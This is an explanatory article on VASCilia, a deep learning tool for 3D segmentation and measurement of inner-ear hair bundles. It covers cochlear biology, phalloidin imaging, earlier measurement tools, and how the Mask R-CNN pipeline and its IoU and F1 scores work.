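# VASCilia, Yasmin Kassim's deep learning tool for measuring the hair cells of the inner ear

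## Hair cells and how researchers photograph them

VASCilia (Vision Analysis StereoCilia) is free, open-source software that finds and measures the sensory hair bundles of the inner ear in 3D microscope images. Yasmin Kassim, a computer scientist in Uri Manor's laboratory at the University of California San Diego, led its development. Kassim, Rosenberg and colleagues described it in full in *VASCilia is an open-source, deep learning-based tool for 3D analysis* (PLOS Biology, 2026). The US National Science Foundation, which partly funds the group, featured the tool in a June 2026 podcast episode, *AI-driven tool targets hearing loss*.

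VASCilia is a laboratory tool for analyzing dissected tissue, mostly from mice, and is not used to test or treat anyone's hearing. Researchers study this tissue because hearing loss is so common. According to WHO's *Deafness and hearing loss* (2026), 430 million people, over 5% of the world's population, need rehabilitation for disabling hearing loss, and more than 1.5 billion have some degree of hearing loss. Those totals include every cause, even ear wax and chronic infections, so they overstate the number of people whose hearing loss comes from problems with the hair cells.

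### From vibration to signal

A hair cell is a sensory cell that turns sound vibration into an electrical signal. Hair cells sit in the cochlea, the snail-shaped spiral of the inner ear, in four rows that follow the spiral. The single inner row (IHC) passes auditory information to the brain, and the three outer rows (OHC1 to OHC3, counting away from the inner row) amplify and sharpen the incoming sound. A human cochlea has only about 3,500 inner and 12,000 outer hair cells, according to *GSP Cochlea* (2026).

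Each hair cell has stiff protrusions on top called stereocilia, which are made mainly of the protein actin. They stand in rows of rising height, like a staircase. Together, a cell's stereocilia form its bundle, which in a mouse is a few micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) tall. Seen from above, the bundle forms a nearly straight line on an inner hair cell and a V or W on an outer hair cell.

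Jia, Li and Li (2025) describe how hair cells turn movement into a signal in *Molecular identity of the mechanotransduction machinery in inner ear hair cells*. Sound sends a wave along the basilar membrane, the elastic strip under the hair cells. As the cells move up and down, their stereocilia bump against a structure above them and bend, as the US National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders (NIDCD) explains in *How do we hear*. A fine filament, the tip link, connects the top of each shorter stereocilium to the side of its taller neighbour. When the bundle tilts towards its tall side, the tip links tighten and pull open ion channels near the tips of the stereocilia. Potassium and calcium flow in, the voltage across the cell membrane changes, and the cell releases a chemical messenger onto the nerve fibres at its base. In experiments on bullfrogs described in *Pharmacological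 Approaches to Hearing Loss* (2024), pushing the bundle the other way had the opposite effect on the voltage.

### Height and direction

Hair cells at the base of the cochlea, the wide outer end of the spiral, respond best to high-pitched sound, and those at the apex respond best to low-pitched sound. Biologists call this arrangement tonotopy. The cells' bundles of stereocilia are short at the base and taller towards the apex. UC San Diego, in *New AI Tool Accelerates Hearing Research with Unprecedented 3D Views*, compared the stereocilia to harp strings, the longer of which give lower notes, although height is only one of several properties that change along the spiral.

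Because of this gradient, a bundle's height means little without its position along the cochlea. *Dysregulation of sonic hedgehog signaling causes hearing loss in ciliopathy mouse models* (2020) measured outer hair cell stereocilia at five positions in normal mice and in mice without a working *Cilk1* gene. The mutants had shorter stereocilia at every position, but heights still rose from base to apex, and the mutants' apical stereocilia were about as long as those from the middle or upper-middle region of a normal cochlea. A researcher who didn't know where a mutant's apical bundle came from could mistake it for a healthy one.

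A bundle senses movement only along the line from its short side to its tall side (*Role of Pcdh15 in the development of intrinsic polarity*, 2025). Neighbouring cells therefore have to point the same way to respond together to a passing wave, and in the cochlea they point towards its outer edge. This shared direction is called planar cell polarity. It arises when two groups of proteins gather at opposite sides of a cell and pair up with their counterparts in the next cell, which spreads the direction through the tissue (Jarysta, Nemelka and colleagues, *Progressive correction of auditory hair cell orientation*, 2026).

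To measure a bundle's orientation, Jarysta and colleagues record its angle relative to the long axis of the cochlea. A correctly placed bundle has an angle of 90° and a fully reversed one 270°. In mice that lacked two of the polarity proteins, VANGL1 and VANGL2, many bundles in the inner row and the third outer row pointed backwards shortly before birth. By the fifth day after birth, nearly all had turned to roughly the right direction. In mice without another protein, GPR156, the bundles in the first two outer rows stay reversed. These mice hear poorly, though defects in the surrounding cells probably contribute. Because bundles can turn after birth, researchers need to know an animal's age to interpret their angles.

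### How bundles come apart

Loud noise can make stereocilia break, fuse or come loose from the membrane above them. *A review of occupational noise-induced hearing loss* (2025) puts the threshold for direct mechanical damage at 130 decibels or more. Noise can also snap the tip links or weaken the actin core of the stereocilia, according to *A Consolidated Understanding of the Contribution of Redox Dysregulation* (2024). Hair cells can repair tip links quickly, but persistent noise can kill the cells. In ageing ears, the stereocilia become disordered, fuse and disappear. Manor told UC San Diego that with noise damage and ageing, the normal pattern tends to break down, and some bundles grow longer while others become shorter.

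Gene defects can also disrupt the hair bundle from early life. Mice with mutations in the gene for either cadherin-23 or protocadherin-15, the two proteins that form the tip link, have malformed bundles and are deaf from birth. Mutations in a third gene, *Myo7a*, also disrupt the bundle, and in people they cause a form of Usher syndrome, which affects hearing and sight.

In all three kinds of mutant mouse, the hair cells are still alive when hearing fails. In *Hair cell loss*, Cortada, Levano and Bodmer (2026) argue more generally from such cases that hair cells often die as a consequence of hearing loss, after the bundle or the nerve connection has already failed. Their evidence from noise is fairly strong. In one experiment with a wide range of noise exposures, damage to the stereocilia appeared immediately and predicted the degree and pattern of permanent hearing loss better than anything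 else the researchers examined. Some parts of the cochlea lost hearing permanently without significant loss of cells.

The evidence from humans is weaker. Researchers can examine a human cochlea only after death, often many years after the hearing loss began. Cortada and colleagues cite a study of human cochleae in which bundle damage matched the hearing loss better than cell death did, but that comparison relies on the only donor with a hearing test on record. An earlier study by the same group found that hair cell loss predicted age-related hearing loss better than damage to nerve fibres or to the tissue that supplies the cochlea with potassium. Some mutations also seem to kill hair cells directly. Still, if Cortada and colleagues are even partly right, counting surviving cells will miss early damage, so researchers need to measure the bundles.

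The human ear does not replace hair cells that die. In fish, amphibians and birds, the supporting cells around a dead hair cell divide or turn into new hair cells. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary constraints impose multiple checkpoints that block mammalian sensory hair cell regeneration*, point out that mammals still have the main gene for making a hair cell, *Atoh1*. They propose that several barriers together block regeneration: the supporting cells are deeply dormant, the signals that would activate them are off, and the surrounding tissue no longer favours regrowth. This hypothesis comes from comparing species, but it fits the finding that newborn mice can replace hair cells for a few days. In National Geographic's *We're getting closer to a breakthrough on hearing loss* (2026), the developmental biologist Brandon Cox says mice lose this ability because, as the cells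 mature, the DNA they would need becomes packed away and hard to reach.

### Dissecting, staining and imaging a cochlea

Researchers cannot sample the cochlea of a living person, so most of this research uses mice. Kassim and colleagues worked mainly with mice 5 and 21 days old. They removed the cochleae, left them overnight at 4 °C in 4% paraformaldehyde, a fixative that preserves the tissue's shape, and dissected out the strip that carries the hair cells. In older animals the surrounding bone has hardened, so many laboratories soften it before dissection by soaking it for about two days in a solution that removes calcium.

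The mice were C57BL/6J, a common laboratory strain that carries a variant of the cadherin-23 gene and loses its hearing early. But in the data that Cortada and colleagues reanalysed, hearing thresholds did not rise significantly until 8 weeks of age, and Kassim's group imaged much younger mice.

Next, the researchers stain the tissue. They make the cell membranes permeable with a detergent, then soak the tissue for 30 minutes in phalloidin, a molecule that binds to actin filaments and is sold already joined to a fluorescent dye. After three washes, they mount the tissue under a thin glass coverslip and place it in a confocal microscope. The microscope scans a laser across the tissue point by point and blocks light from above or below the plane in focus, so each image shows one thin slice. It then moves the focus down a small step and scans again. Together, the slices form a 3D image of the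 tissue, called a stack.

Each pixel in these stacks is 43 nanometres wide, so a bundle three micrometres long would cover about 70 pixels if it lay flat. The paper gives the distance between slices as 0.110 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom. The intended unit must be micrometres, since another laboratory's stacks in the same paper have slices 250 nanometres apart. The images are then more than twice as coarse in depth as they are across.

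Phalloidin is quick and makes stereocilia glow brightly, but it binds to every actin filament in the tissue. The 2024 preprint *VASCilia (Vision Analysis StereoCilia)* names this as a central difficulty in its abstract. According to *Initiation and formation of stereocilia* (Chakravarthy, Ladher and van Zanten, 2026), a belt of actin runs around each hair cell where it meets its neighbours, and a dense actin mesh called the cuticular plate anchors the stereocilia from directly under the bundle. Young cells are also covered in microvilli, tiny actin projections from which the stereocilia develop.

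A simple rule such as "keep every point brighter than a set value" joins each bundle to the cuticular plate at its foot, because phalloidin stains both. It also joins bundles that are crowded together. Raising the cut-off removes the fainter bundles first. More selective stains exist, and one laboratory whose images Kassim's group tried had used an antibody to label the stereocilia, but that method took an overnight incubation and two further hours. Staining the plate can also be useful. Jarysta and colleagues read a bundle's direction partly from a small gap in the plate, which they can see only because phalloidin stains the plate around it.

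### Neural networks and their scores

A person looking at such a stack picks out bundles by shape and position as well as brightness. Kassim and colleagues used convolutional neural networks to get a computer to do something similar. A convolutional neural network is a long sequence of calculations that turns an image into an answer. Its first layer slides small grids of numbers, called filters, over the image, and each filter gives a high value wherever the light and dark points match its pattern, such as an edge. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, so they respond to larger patterns, such as the V of an outer hair cell's bundle.

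The computer sets the numbers in the filters during training. Developers supply images on which people have already marked the right answers. The computer compares the network's output with those answers, changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Marked microscope images are scarce, so developers often start with a network already trained on everyday photographs (transfer learning) and add rotated or otherwise altered copies of their own images (augmentation). Fine-tuning means training a finished network a little further on new images, such as those from another laboratory.

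A network can reproduce its training answers almost perfectly and still fail on tissue it has not seen, so developers measure its performance only on test images kept out of training. Because neighbouring slices in a stack look nearly alike, a test slice is hardly new to a network that trained on the slice next to it. For the model that outlines bundles, Kassim and colleagues assigned each stack entirely to training or to testing.

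The network's output depends on the task. In classification, it is one label for a whole image, such as "base" or "apex". In detection, it is a box around each object, which is enough for counting cells. But a box also includes background and parts of neighbouring bundles, so it gives no reliable volume or shape. Instance segmentation marks which points of the image belong to which bundle. The points assigned to one bundle are its mask, and in a stack the mask is a solid 3D shape that a program can measure.

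Precision, recall and F1 measure how well a program finds objects. Suppose a stack contains 50 bundles and the program marks 48 objects, of which 45 are real bundles and 3 are scraps of other actin, so it misses 5 bundles. Precision is the share of marked objects that are real, 45/48 or about 0.94. Recall is the share of real bundles that the program found, 45/50 or 0.90. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or about 0.92 in this example. F1 falls sharply if either precision or recall is low, so a program cannot get a high score by marking everything or by marking only the easiest bundles.

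The usual formula for accuracy also counts everything that a program correctly leaves unmarked, which in these images would be the vast empty background. Kassim and colleagues exclude this background when they score their outlines. In the example, accuracy is then 45 correct bundles out of 53 (the 45, the 3 false ones and the 5 missed), or about 0.85, while the F1 for the same performance is 0.92. All these figures depend on how closely a mask must match the hand-drawn one to count as correct. Researchers set a minimum overlap, measured as intersection over union (IoU).

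## Measuring hair bundles before 2024

Before VASCilia, researchers measured most hair bundles by hand in Fiji, a free image-analysis program built on an older one called ImageJ. To measure a bundle's height, the researcher opens the stack, finds the tallest stereocilium and marks the point where it leaves the cell. The researcher then scrolls through the slices until the stereocilium ends, and marks the tip there. Each mark has three coordinates: two for its position in the picture and one for the depth of its slice. The height is the straight-line distance between the marks:

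height = √(Δx² + Δy² + Δz²)

Pixels and slices differ in size, so the researcher first converts each difference between the tip and the base to micrometres. Suppose the tip lies 30 pixels to the right of the base, 40 pixels further up the image and 20 slices higher. With pixels 0.043 micrometres wide and slices 0.11 micrometres apart, the three differences are 1.29, 1.72 and 2.20 micrometres, and the height is about 3.1 micrometres. Without the depth, the result would be 2.15 micrometres, which is 30% too short.

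A straight line also underestimates the length of a bent stereocilium. *AAV-mediated rescue of Eps8 expression in vivo restores hair-cell function*, a study of gene therapy in deaf mice, used Fiji to cut through the stack from the side, so that each bundle appeared in profile, and then traced the tallest stereocilium with a line that could follow its bends. *Loss of Baiap2l2 destabilizes the transducing stereocilia of cochlear hair cells* describes a partly automatic version, in which Fiji turns the side view black and white and fits an ellipse to each stereocilium. The ellipse's long and short axes give the stereocilium's approximate length and width, with errors of about 15% for length and 40% for width. These measurements are accurate enough to follow changes as a mouse grows, but not to give exact dimensions.

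Scanning electron microscopes produce much sharper pictures, but only of surfaces, and a stereocilium that leans towards the viewer looks shorter than it is. The method in *Mechanotransduction current is essential for stability of the transducing stereocilia* corrects for this. The researchers found the angle at which the tallest stereocilia pointed straight along the electron beam, tilted the sample from there by a known amount, and calculated the true height from the apparent length.

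Fixing and staining seem to change stereocilia heights very little. *Dimensions of a Living Cochlear Hair Bundle* compared living bundles from 11-day-old mice with lightly fixed, phalloidin-stained ones. The tallest row was about 4% shorter in the fixed tissue, and the second row did not differ significantly. However, this comparison covers only mild fixation, and Kassim's group fixed its tissue overnight.

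The main problem with measuring hair bundles by hand is the time it takes, which Kassim and colleagues put at 5.5 minutes per bundle in Fiji. Buswinka, Osgood and colleagues (2023) report in *The hair cell analysis toolbox is a precise and fully automated pipeline* that researchers therefore commonly sample small areas at the base, middle and apex of the cochlea and ignore the rest.

### Measuring every stereocilium

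The height of the tallest stereocilium describes only a small part of a bundle. In *Control of stereocilia length during development of hair bundles*, Krey, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023) measured the individual stereocilia of inner hair cells in mice from birth to three weeks of age. They used a microscope that can resolve details of about 150 nanometres, compared with about 230 for a typical confocal microscope.

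The researchers analyzed the images in Imaris, a commercial program that wraps a 3D surface around each bright object. They still did much of the work by hand, cutting apart surfaces that joined neighbouring stereocilia, adding surfaces that the program had missed, and labelling each one with its cell and row. Imaris often could not make a surface for short stereocilia that were about as bright as the cuticular plate beneath them. The program then fitted the smallest box around each surface. The researchers took the longest side of the box as the stereocilium's length and the average of the other two as its width.

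This work showed that the tallest row of stereocilia in a bundle stayed the same length for about eight days after birth, then nearly doubled by day 21. The second row shrank during the first eight days and then stopped. In mice without working cadherin-23 or protocadherin-15, the tip-link proteins, the average length of the stereocilia was close to normal, but neighbours in the same row were no longer the same length. A researcher who measured one stereocilium per bundle could easily have missed this variation.

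The mutant comparisons alone included at least 368 cells, from four mouse lines at two ages, with 23 or 24 mutant cells and as many control cells for each line and age. The researchers had more than 7,000 surfaces to check, counting only the 20 central stereocilia in the two tallest rows of each cell. All the cells were inner hair cells from one stretch near the apex. The researchers also knew which bundles were mutant, because the defects were obvious. That is a weakness when people correct the surfaces by hand, although it was probably unavoidable.

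### Counting cells automatically

The computer-vision researchers Bernardis and Yu made an early attempt at automation in 2009, using brightness to separate the structures in an image. Kassim and colleagues object that such methods rely on brightness alone, which is unreliable in phalloidin-stained tissue.

Most later tools were designed to find hair cells rather than to measure their bundles. Urata, Iida and colleagues (2019), in *Cellular cartography of the organ of Corti based on optical tissue clearing*, mapped all the hair cells of a mouse cochlea without dissecting it out of the bone. To make the sample transparent, they removed calcium from the bone, dissolved fats that scatter light, and soaked the sample in a liquid that bends light by an amount between that of bone and soft tissue. An antibody against myosin 7a (MYO7A), a protein found in the bodies of hair cells, made the cells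 glow. The procedure took about five days, of which only four hours were spent on imaging and 30 minutes on analysis.

Their software fitted a spiral to the row of inner hair cells and used it to straighten the image. It then searched for cells in two stages, using one machine learning model to discard false signals and others to recover cells that the first search had missed. It gave the 3D position of each cell and estimated where cells had died from gaps in the rows. Compared with a human count, the software found 97.9% of the inner and 98.8% of the outer hair cells, and 99.7% of the cells it marked were real. A standard method that splits an image along the darker lines between bright regions found about three quarters of the cells.

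These maps contain almost no information about bundles. Each point in the images was about one micrometre across, so a bundle three micrometres tall would span only about three points. The stain also marked the cell body rather than the stereocilia. But the clearing method preserves phalloidin staining, so a sharper scan could in principle have shown the bundles. Buswinka and colleagues also point out that the software relies on the regular layout of the cochlea and fails where there is a fourth row of outer hair cells, which sometimes occurs in healthy tissue.

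In 2021 Cortada, Levano and Bodmer, with two colleagues, published *A deep learning approach to quantify auditory hair cells*. They used StarDist, a neural network that outlines rounded objects by estimating the distance from a point inside to the edge in many directions. They applied it to maximum projections, which are flat images that keep only the brightest value at each point across all the slices. The method produced 2D outlines and a count, but no depth. According to Buswinka and colleagues, it did not distinguish inner from outer hair cells.

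Buswinka and colleagues addressed the first of these problems with their program, the Hair Cell Analysis Toolbox (HCAT). It also flattens a stack into a maximum projection, usually of tissue stained for both MYO7A and actin. A neural network then draws a box around each bundle and the cuticular plate under it, labels the cell as inner or outer, and gives a confidence score. The program discards boxes with low scores and boxes that overlap too much. If the image shows a whole cochlea, it also draws a curve along the spiral and uses each cell's position to estimate the pitch the cell responds to best. With a suitable graphics card, the analysis usually takes less than 90 seconds.

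The researchers trained HCAT's network on 26,525 hair cells from mice, humans and guinea pigs, supplied by nine laboratories. On eight mouse cochleae that they had marked by hand, HCAT found 98.6% of the cells and almost never confused the two types. The 98.6% figure may be slightly too high, because they had chosen the program's cut-off values by testing combinations on eight hand-marked cochleae, apparently the same ones. In a harder test, they used data from two other laboratories, which had treated cochleae with drugs that kill hair cells. HCAT counted 7.3% too few cells in one set and 1.5% too many in the other, but still reproduced the main finding of each study. It cannot count missing cells, because the images gave too little reliable information about where cells had been.

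By 2024 developers had plenty of data for this kind of task. *Large-scale annotated dataset for cochlear hair cell detection and classification* provides more than 107,000 hair cells from six kinds of animal, including humans, each labeled as inner or outer.

### Measuring direction automatically

Measuring a bundle's direction by hand is also slow. For *Comparison of Phenotypes between Different vangl2 Mutants Demonstrates Dominant Effects*, researchers measured one cell at a time with an angle tool in ImageJ. They drew one arm of the angle from the kinocilium, a single antenna-like projection beside the young bundle, across the centre of the cell. They drew the other arm parallel to three neighbouring cells in the same row. The tool measures only up to 180°, so for reversed cells they subtracted the reading from 360°.

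*PCP auto count* (Stansak, Baum and colleagues, May 2024), published a month before the first VASCilia preprint, describes an add-on for Fiji that automates this step. The user flattens the stack and turns it into a black-and-white image in which the top of each cell is a white patch. In the preferred stain, which labels the protein βII-spectrin, the small gap in the cuticular plate appears as a black hole in the patch. The program finds the centres of the patch and the hole and calculates the angle of the line between them.

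In 24 images of mouse cochleae, PCP Auto Count found 1,538 of 1,541 hair cells. A third researcher looked at the arrows the program had drawn and rated 94% to 98% of them perfect, depending on the user and the region of the cochlea. Checking an arrow already drawn is a less strict test than measuring the angle independently. Manual preparation also seems to have affected the results a great deal. The two users worked separately from the same 24 images, but the published results list 1,511 measured cells for one and 983 for the other.

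The program did worse with phalloidin than with the spectrin stain. On the same tissue, it measured 385 outer hair cells with phalloidin and 428 with spectrin. The average angle was 80° with both, but the spread was almost twice as wide with phalloidin, so individual readings were less reliable. Kassim and colleagues found that the program did not work well on their own images because the holes were unclear, especially where contrast was low.

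### What a flat image leaves out

Counting works well on flat images because hair cells stand side by side in a single layer, so flattening the stack rarely hides one cell behind another. A count also needs only one mark per cell. Flattening preserves direction within the plane of the tissue, but it loses height because the projection discards the difference in depth between base and tip. An upright bundle appears as a small patch, while a bundle of the same height that has fallen over appears at full length, so a researcher could mistake a change in tilt for a change in growth.

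An outline also cannot give a bundle's volume, because two bundles with identical outlines can have very different depths. A box is even worse, because it does not follow the outline.

A flat image does contain brightness values, but they can be a misleading measure of how much stain or protein is in each bundle. *The Hair Cell Analysis Toolbox*, a 2021 preprint by Buswinka, Rosenberg and Indzhykulian on an earlier version of HCAT, explains why. A maximum projection keeps the brightest reading at each point, and in a noisy image the brightest of many readings is usually too high. It also discards how many slices the signal fills, so a thin structure can look as bright as a thick one. Adding the slices together avoids that second problem, but the total then depends on how the cell is tilted and includes light from whatever lies above or below the bundle, which in a phalloidin image can include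 the cuticular plate. To measure the signal in one bundle, a program has to identify which points in each slice belong to it.

The version of HCAT in the 2021 preprint included a second neural network that produced a 3D mask for each hair cell, so that researchers could measure the fluorescence inside it. The mask covered the MYO7A-stained cell body, not the bundle. The developers trained this network on 17 stacks in which they had traced every cell by hand. It did better than Cellpose, a general-purpose program that in one case outlined only 17% of the cells, but it still missed cells, partly because the developers had set it to reject uncertain ones. The 2023 paper describes only HCAT's boxes, not these masks.

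Kassim and colleagues call VASCilia the first software designed specifically for 3D segmentation of stereocilia bundles. The claim is consistent with the machine learning tools described here, since none produces a 3D mask for each bundle. Krey and colleagues had made 3D models of stereocilia earlier, but they used general-purpose software and made extensive corrections by hand. The 2021 preprint had already applied AI-based 3D instance segmentation to whole hair cells, so VASCilia did not introduce the technique to hearing research. Two of the preprint's three authors, David Rosenberg and Artur Indzhykulian, later worked on VASCilia.

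## The first version and its 3D segmentation, June 2024

Yasmin Kassim came to hearing research from computer vision. She earned a PhD in computer engineering at the University of Missouri–Columbia. Her web page, *Research Projects*, lists work ranging from tracing blood vessels in the membrane around the mouse brain to spotting wild turkeys in thermal video from drones. She then moved to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to work on malaria screening.

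Two of her malaria projects anticipated parts of VASCilia. Red blood cells in a smear often touch or overlap, so a program that looks only for patches of a certain brightness can count a clump as one cell. To separate the cells, Kassim, Palaniappan and colleagues (2020), in *Clustering-Based Dual Deep Learning Architecture for Detecting Red Blood Cells*, used one neural network to mark out each clump and a second to draw a box around every cell inside it. Their program detected cells with an accuracy above 97% in images from 193 patients. A year later, Kassim, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnosing Malaria Patients with Plasmodium falciparum and vivax Using Deep Learning*, used two networks that are also in VASCilia, Mask R-CNN to find possible malaria parasites and ResNet50 to discard the false ones.

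Kassim then worked at Akoya Biosciences before joining Uri Manor's laboratory as a postdoctoral researcher. Her Schmidt AI in Science fellowship came after the first version of VASCilia. UC San Diego lists her among the fellows for 2025 to 2027, with Manor as her scientific mentor and Marc Niethammer as her AI mentor. Her fellowship project is to build AI tools for studying organelles, the small working structures inside cells.

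Manor has had severe-to-profound hearing loss since birth and relies on hearing aids, according to Manor Lab's *Meet Our Team*. His group also studies cancer and diseases of the nervous system, but he has studied stereocilia since his doctorate. UC San Diego's *Uri Manor* lists a 2011 paper, written with his supervisor Bechara Kachar, on how the protein EPS8 helps control the length of stereocilia. In 2016 he went to the Salk Institute to direct its microscopy centre, and in 2021 he set up his own laboratory there. According to The Scientist's *Hearing Loss May Be the Canary in the Coal Mine for Dementia*, he also developed a deep learning tool that improves poor microscope images. He moved to UC San Diego in 2023.

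Manor was also a senior author of the *Eps8* gene therapy study in which researchers traced stereocilia by hand in Fiji. He told UC San Diego that gene therapy was a major reason for building VASCilia, because these experiments require consistent measurements of every cell.

### What users could do in June 2024

The group posted its first description of the tool, *VASCilia (Vision Analysis StereoCilia)*, on 17 June 2024 and released the code with it. VASCilia is a plugin for napari, a free Python-based viewer for 3D images. The user opens an image stack from a Zeiss or Leica microscope. The program reads the physical size of each voxel (the 3D counterpart of a pixel) from the file, adjusts the contrast and displays the slices.

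After some preparation, the user presses a button and the program produces a numbered mask for each bundle. The user deletes any unwanted masks, and the program can then calculate heights, directions and other measurements from the rest. It saves every intermediate result in a single file, so a colleague can reopen the analysis and check it.

Preparation consisted of two manual steps. First, the user had to select the useful slices, because a stack usually also includes early slices that show no cells and late ones that are dim and noisy. Trimming too tightly could affect the results by cutting off part of a bundle before the program processed it.

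The second step was rotating the stack so that the rows of hair cells ran horizontally. Tissue can lie at any angle under the microscope, but some of the later calculations depend on this orientation. For example, the program takes the mask's highest point in the picture as the tip of the bundle. PyPI's *Napari VASCilia*, the tool's page in the public catalogue of Python software, said that both steps would be automated "in the near future", and the group later trained a network for each.

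The first version was also harder to install than an ordinary plugin. The software library it used for outlining does not run directly on Windows, so Windows users had to set up Linux inside Windows. The researchers ran everything on one powerful desktop computer with a 16-gigabyte graphics card, which many laboratories can afford.

Users could adjust most of the automatic results by dragging points or reassigning cells, but according to the preprint, they could not adjust the masks this way. A laboratory that found the masks unsatisfactory could instead copy them into a separate training layer, correct them there, and use the corrected versions to fine-tune the network.

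### The hand-drawn outlines

To train the network, Kassim's group needed stacks in which people had outlined every bundle. David Rosenberg took most of the images. Five undergraduate students drew the outlines in the Computer Vision Annotation Tool (CVAT), a free program for marking up images. In each slice, the annotator draws a polygon around a bundle and gives it the same number as in the slices above and below. CVAT can help follow an object from one slice to the next, but Kassim and her colleagues describe the work as cumbersome and slow. Kassim and the biologists who had taken the images checked and corrected the outlines.

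The finished set covered 45 stacks from 5-day-old mice, with an average of about 42 bundles in each. The researchers divided the stacks as follows:

| Purpose | Stacks | Inner bundles | Outer bundles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 30 | 270 | 940 | 1,210 |
| Validation | 5 | 47 | 170 | 217 |
| Testing | 10 | 93 | 350 | 443 |
| All | 45 | 410 | 1,460 | 1,870 |

Developers generally use a validation set to compare settings and decide when to stop training, so they need a third set for the final test.

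The network was trained on 1,210 bundles, far fewer than the 34,213 red blood cells that Kassim's group had outlined for its malaria work. But each bundle appears in several slices, so it provides several training outlines.

The preprint's abstract gives about 55 stacks for the dataset but reports the same 1,870 bundles. The extra ten are probably the stacks from 21-day-old mice that the group used in training the release version. The abstract of the 2026 paper also gives about 55 stacks but reports 502 inner and 1,703 outer bundles. That is 335 more bundles, a plausible number for ten more stacks.

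### Outlining bundles in one slice

To build 3D masks, VASCilia first uses Mask R-CNN to outline the bundles in each slice separately. A simpler procedure then matches outlines of the same bundle across successive slices.

The first part of Mask R-CNN is ResNet50, a convolutional neural network with 50 layers. Its early layers locate simple patterns precisely, while its later layers detect whole shapes but locate them only roughly. A feature pyramid network combines their outputs so that the program can recognise and precisely locate both large and small objects.

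Another part of the network scans the combined output and proposes boxes that might contain an object. The final part scores each box from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain a bundle, corrects the box's position, and marks which pixels inside it belong to the bundle. Kassim and colleagues set the cut-off score at 0.5. Faster R-CNN, the older network that Kassim had used to find blood cells, draws boxes around objects but does not mark their pixels.

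Mask R-CNN processes each box on its own, so it can give two touching bundles separate masks, which a brightness cut-off cannot do. The network can also learn from the hand-drawn examples to leave out the cuticular plate.

The researchers used transfer learning, starting from a network trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined the objects. They could start from this network because they worked with flat slices, which have the same form as photographs, rather than whole stacks. They then trained it on their own slices for 50,000 rounds to find a single kind of object. The learning rate, which controls how much the network's numbers change in each round, was 0.00025.

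Mask R-CNN processes each slice separately, so it may miss a bundle where the signal drops out. A person who is unsure about a faint patch can scroll up and down through the slices to see whether it continues.

### Linking the outlines through the stack

The first stage produces a set of outlines for each slice but doesn't record which ones belong to the same bundle. The linking procedure starts at the first slice and gives each outline its own track, a running record of one bundle. In the next slice, it counts how many pixels each new outline shares with the latest outline in every track. Each new outline joins the track with which it shares the most pixels, or starts a new track if it has no significant overlap with any.

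Suppose the first slice contains two outlines, which become tracks 1 and 2, and the second slice contains three. The first of these shares 310 pixels with track 1 and 20 with track 2, so it joins track 1. The second shares 280 pixels with track 2 and joins that track. The third overlaps neither track, so it starts track 3, as a bundle that begins at a different depth should.

In the third slice, two outlines overlap track 1, by 220 and 90 pixels. The rule assigns the track to the outline with the larger overlap, and the smaller outline can start track 4. A new track is correct if the smaller outline is a neighbouring bundle that leans over the first. But if the network has split a single bundle because the stain was patchy, the program has given one bundle two tracks. Overlap alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

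The network can also make the opposite mistake and draw one outline around two touching bundles. The whole outline then joins whichever track it overlaps more, so one bundle gains some of its neighbour's volume and the neighbour loses a slice.

The published steps do not specify how many pixels count as a significant overlap. When several outlines match the same track, the only instruction is to "consider" starting new tracks for the outlines that are not chosen. There is also no step for closing a track, so if the program works exactly as described, a bundle that the network misses in one slice can rejoin its track in the next. This would partly make up for the network's narrow view. Readers can check the exact behaviour in the code.

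Slices are so close together that a bundle usually moves very little from one to the next, which makes the correct match clear. Each bundle also needs few links. In one stack described in the 2026 paper, upright bundles spanned five slices and tilted ones spanned ten.

### How well the masks matched

To score a finished mask, Kassim and colleagues compared it with the hand-drawn one by calculating their intersection over union (IoU):

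IoU = volume shared by both masks / volume covered by either mask

If two masks of 100 voxels each share 82 voxels, together they cover 100 + 100 − 82 = 118 voxels, so their IoU is 82/118, or 0.69. This is lower than the shared fraction of each mask, 0.82, because every voxel of disagreement both reduces the shared volume and increases the total.

Small boundary errors lower IoU most for small, thin objects, which have a lot of surface for their volume. A bundle shaped like a block 60 voxels long, 10 wide and 10 deep would contain 6,000 voxels. A mask one voxel too tight on every side would contain 58 × 8 × 8, or 3,712 voxels, and its IoU would be only 0.62, even though the error would be hard to see on screen. This makes it believable that masks with an IoU between 0.7 and 0.8 look almost perfectly aligned, as Kassim and colleagues say.

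For the main test, the researchers counted a mask as correct if its IoU with a hand-drawn bundle was at least 0.5. Two masks of equal size reach that level when they share two-thirds of their volume. If two masks overlapped the same hand-drawn bundle, the one with more overlap counted as the match and the other as a false positive. The score therefore penalised bundles that the linking step had split.

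The researchers sorted the ten test stacks into six typical ones, with well-separated rows, and four complex ones, with problems such as noise, uneven contrast and overlapping bundles. The average F1 score was 99.4% on the typical stacks and 95.7% on the complex ones.

They also reported "accuracy" of 98.8% and 91.9%. The formula in the preprint leaves out missed bundles, but the results behave as if the researchers had counted them:

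accuracy = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of correct masks, FP the number of false ones and FN the number of missed bundles. In the same terms, F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so each score can be calculated from the other:

F1 = 2 × accuracy / (1 + accuracy)

An accuracy of 98.8% gives an F1 of 99.4%, as reported. An accuracy of 91.9% gives an F1 of 95.8%, which is 0.1 percentage points above the reported figure, and averaging scores over several stacks can produce that gap. The printed formula could also yield these numbers, but only if the program had missed almost no bundles. A misprint seems more likely, because the 2026 paper includes missed cases in its accuracy formula for another of the tool's networks.

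The accuracy figures therefore add no information to the F1 scores, but they make the errors easier to picture. If the 443 test bundles were spread evenly over the ten stacks, the typical stacks would contain about 266 and the complex ones about 177. The scores would then correspond to roughly 3 errors in the typical stacks and 15 in the complex ones. A mask that overlaps its bundle too little counts as two errors, a false mask and a missed bundle, so the number of bundles affected could be smaller.

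These are very good results for finding bundles and separating neighbouring ones. They are weaker evidence about shape, because an IoU of 0.5 allows large errors. A mask entirely inside the true bundle with only half its volume would still pass.

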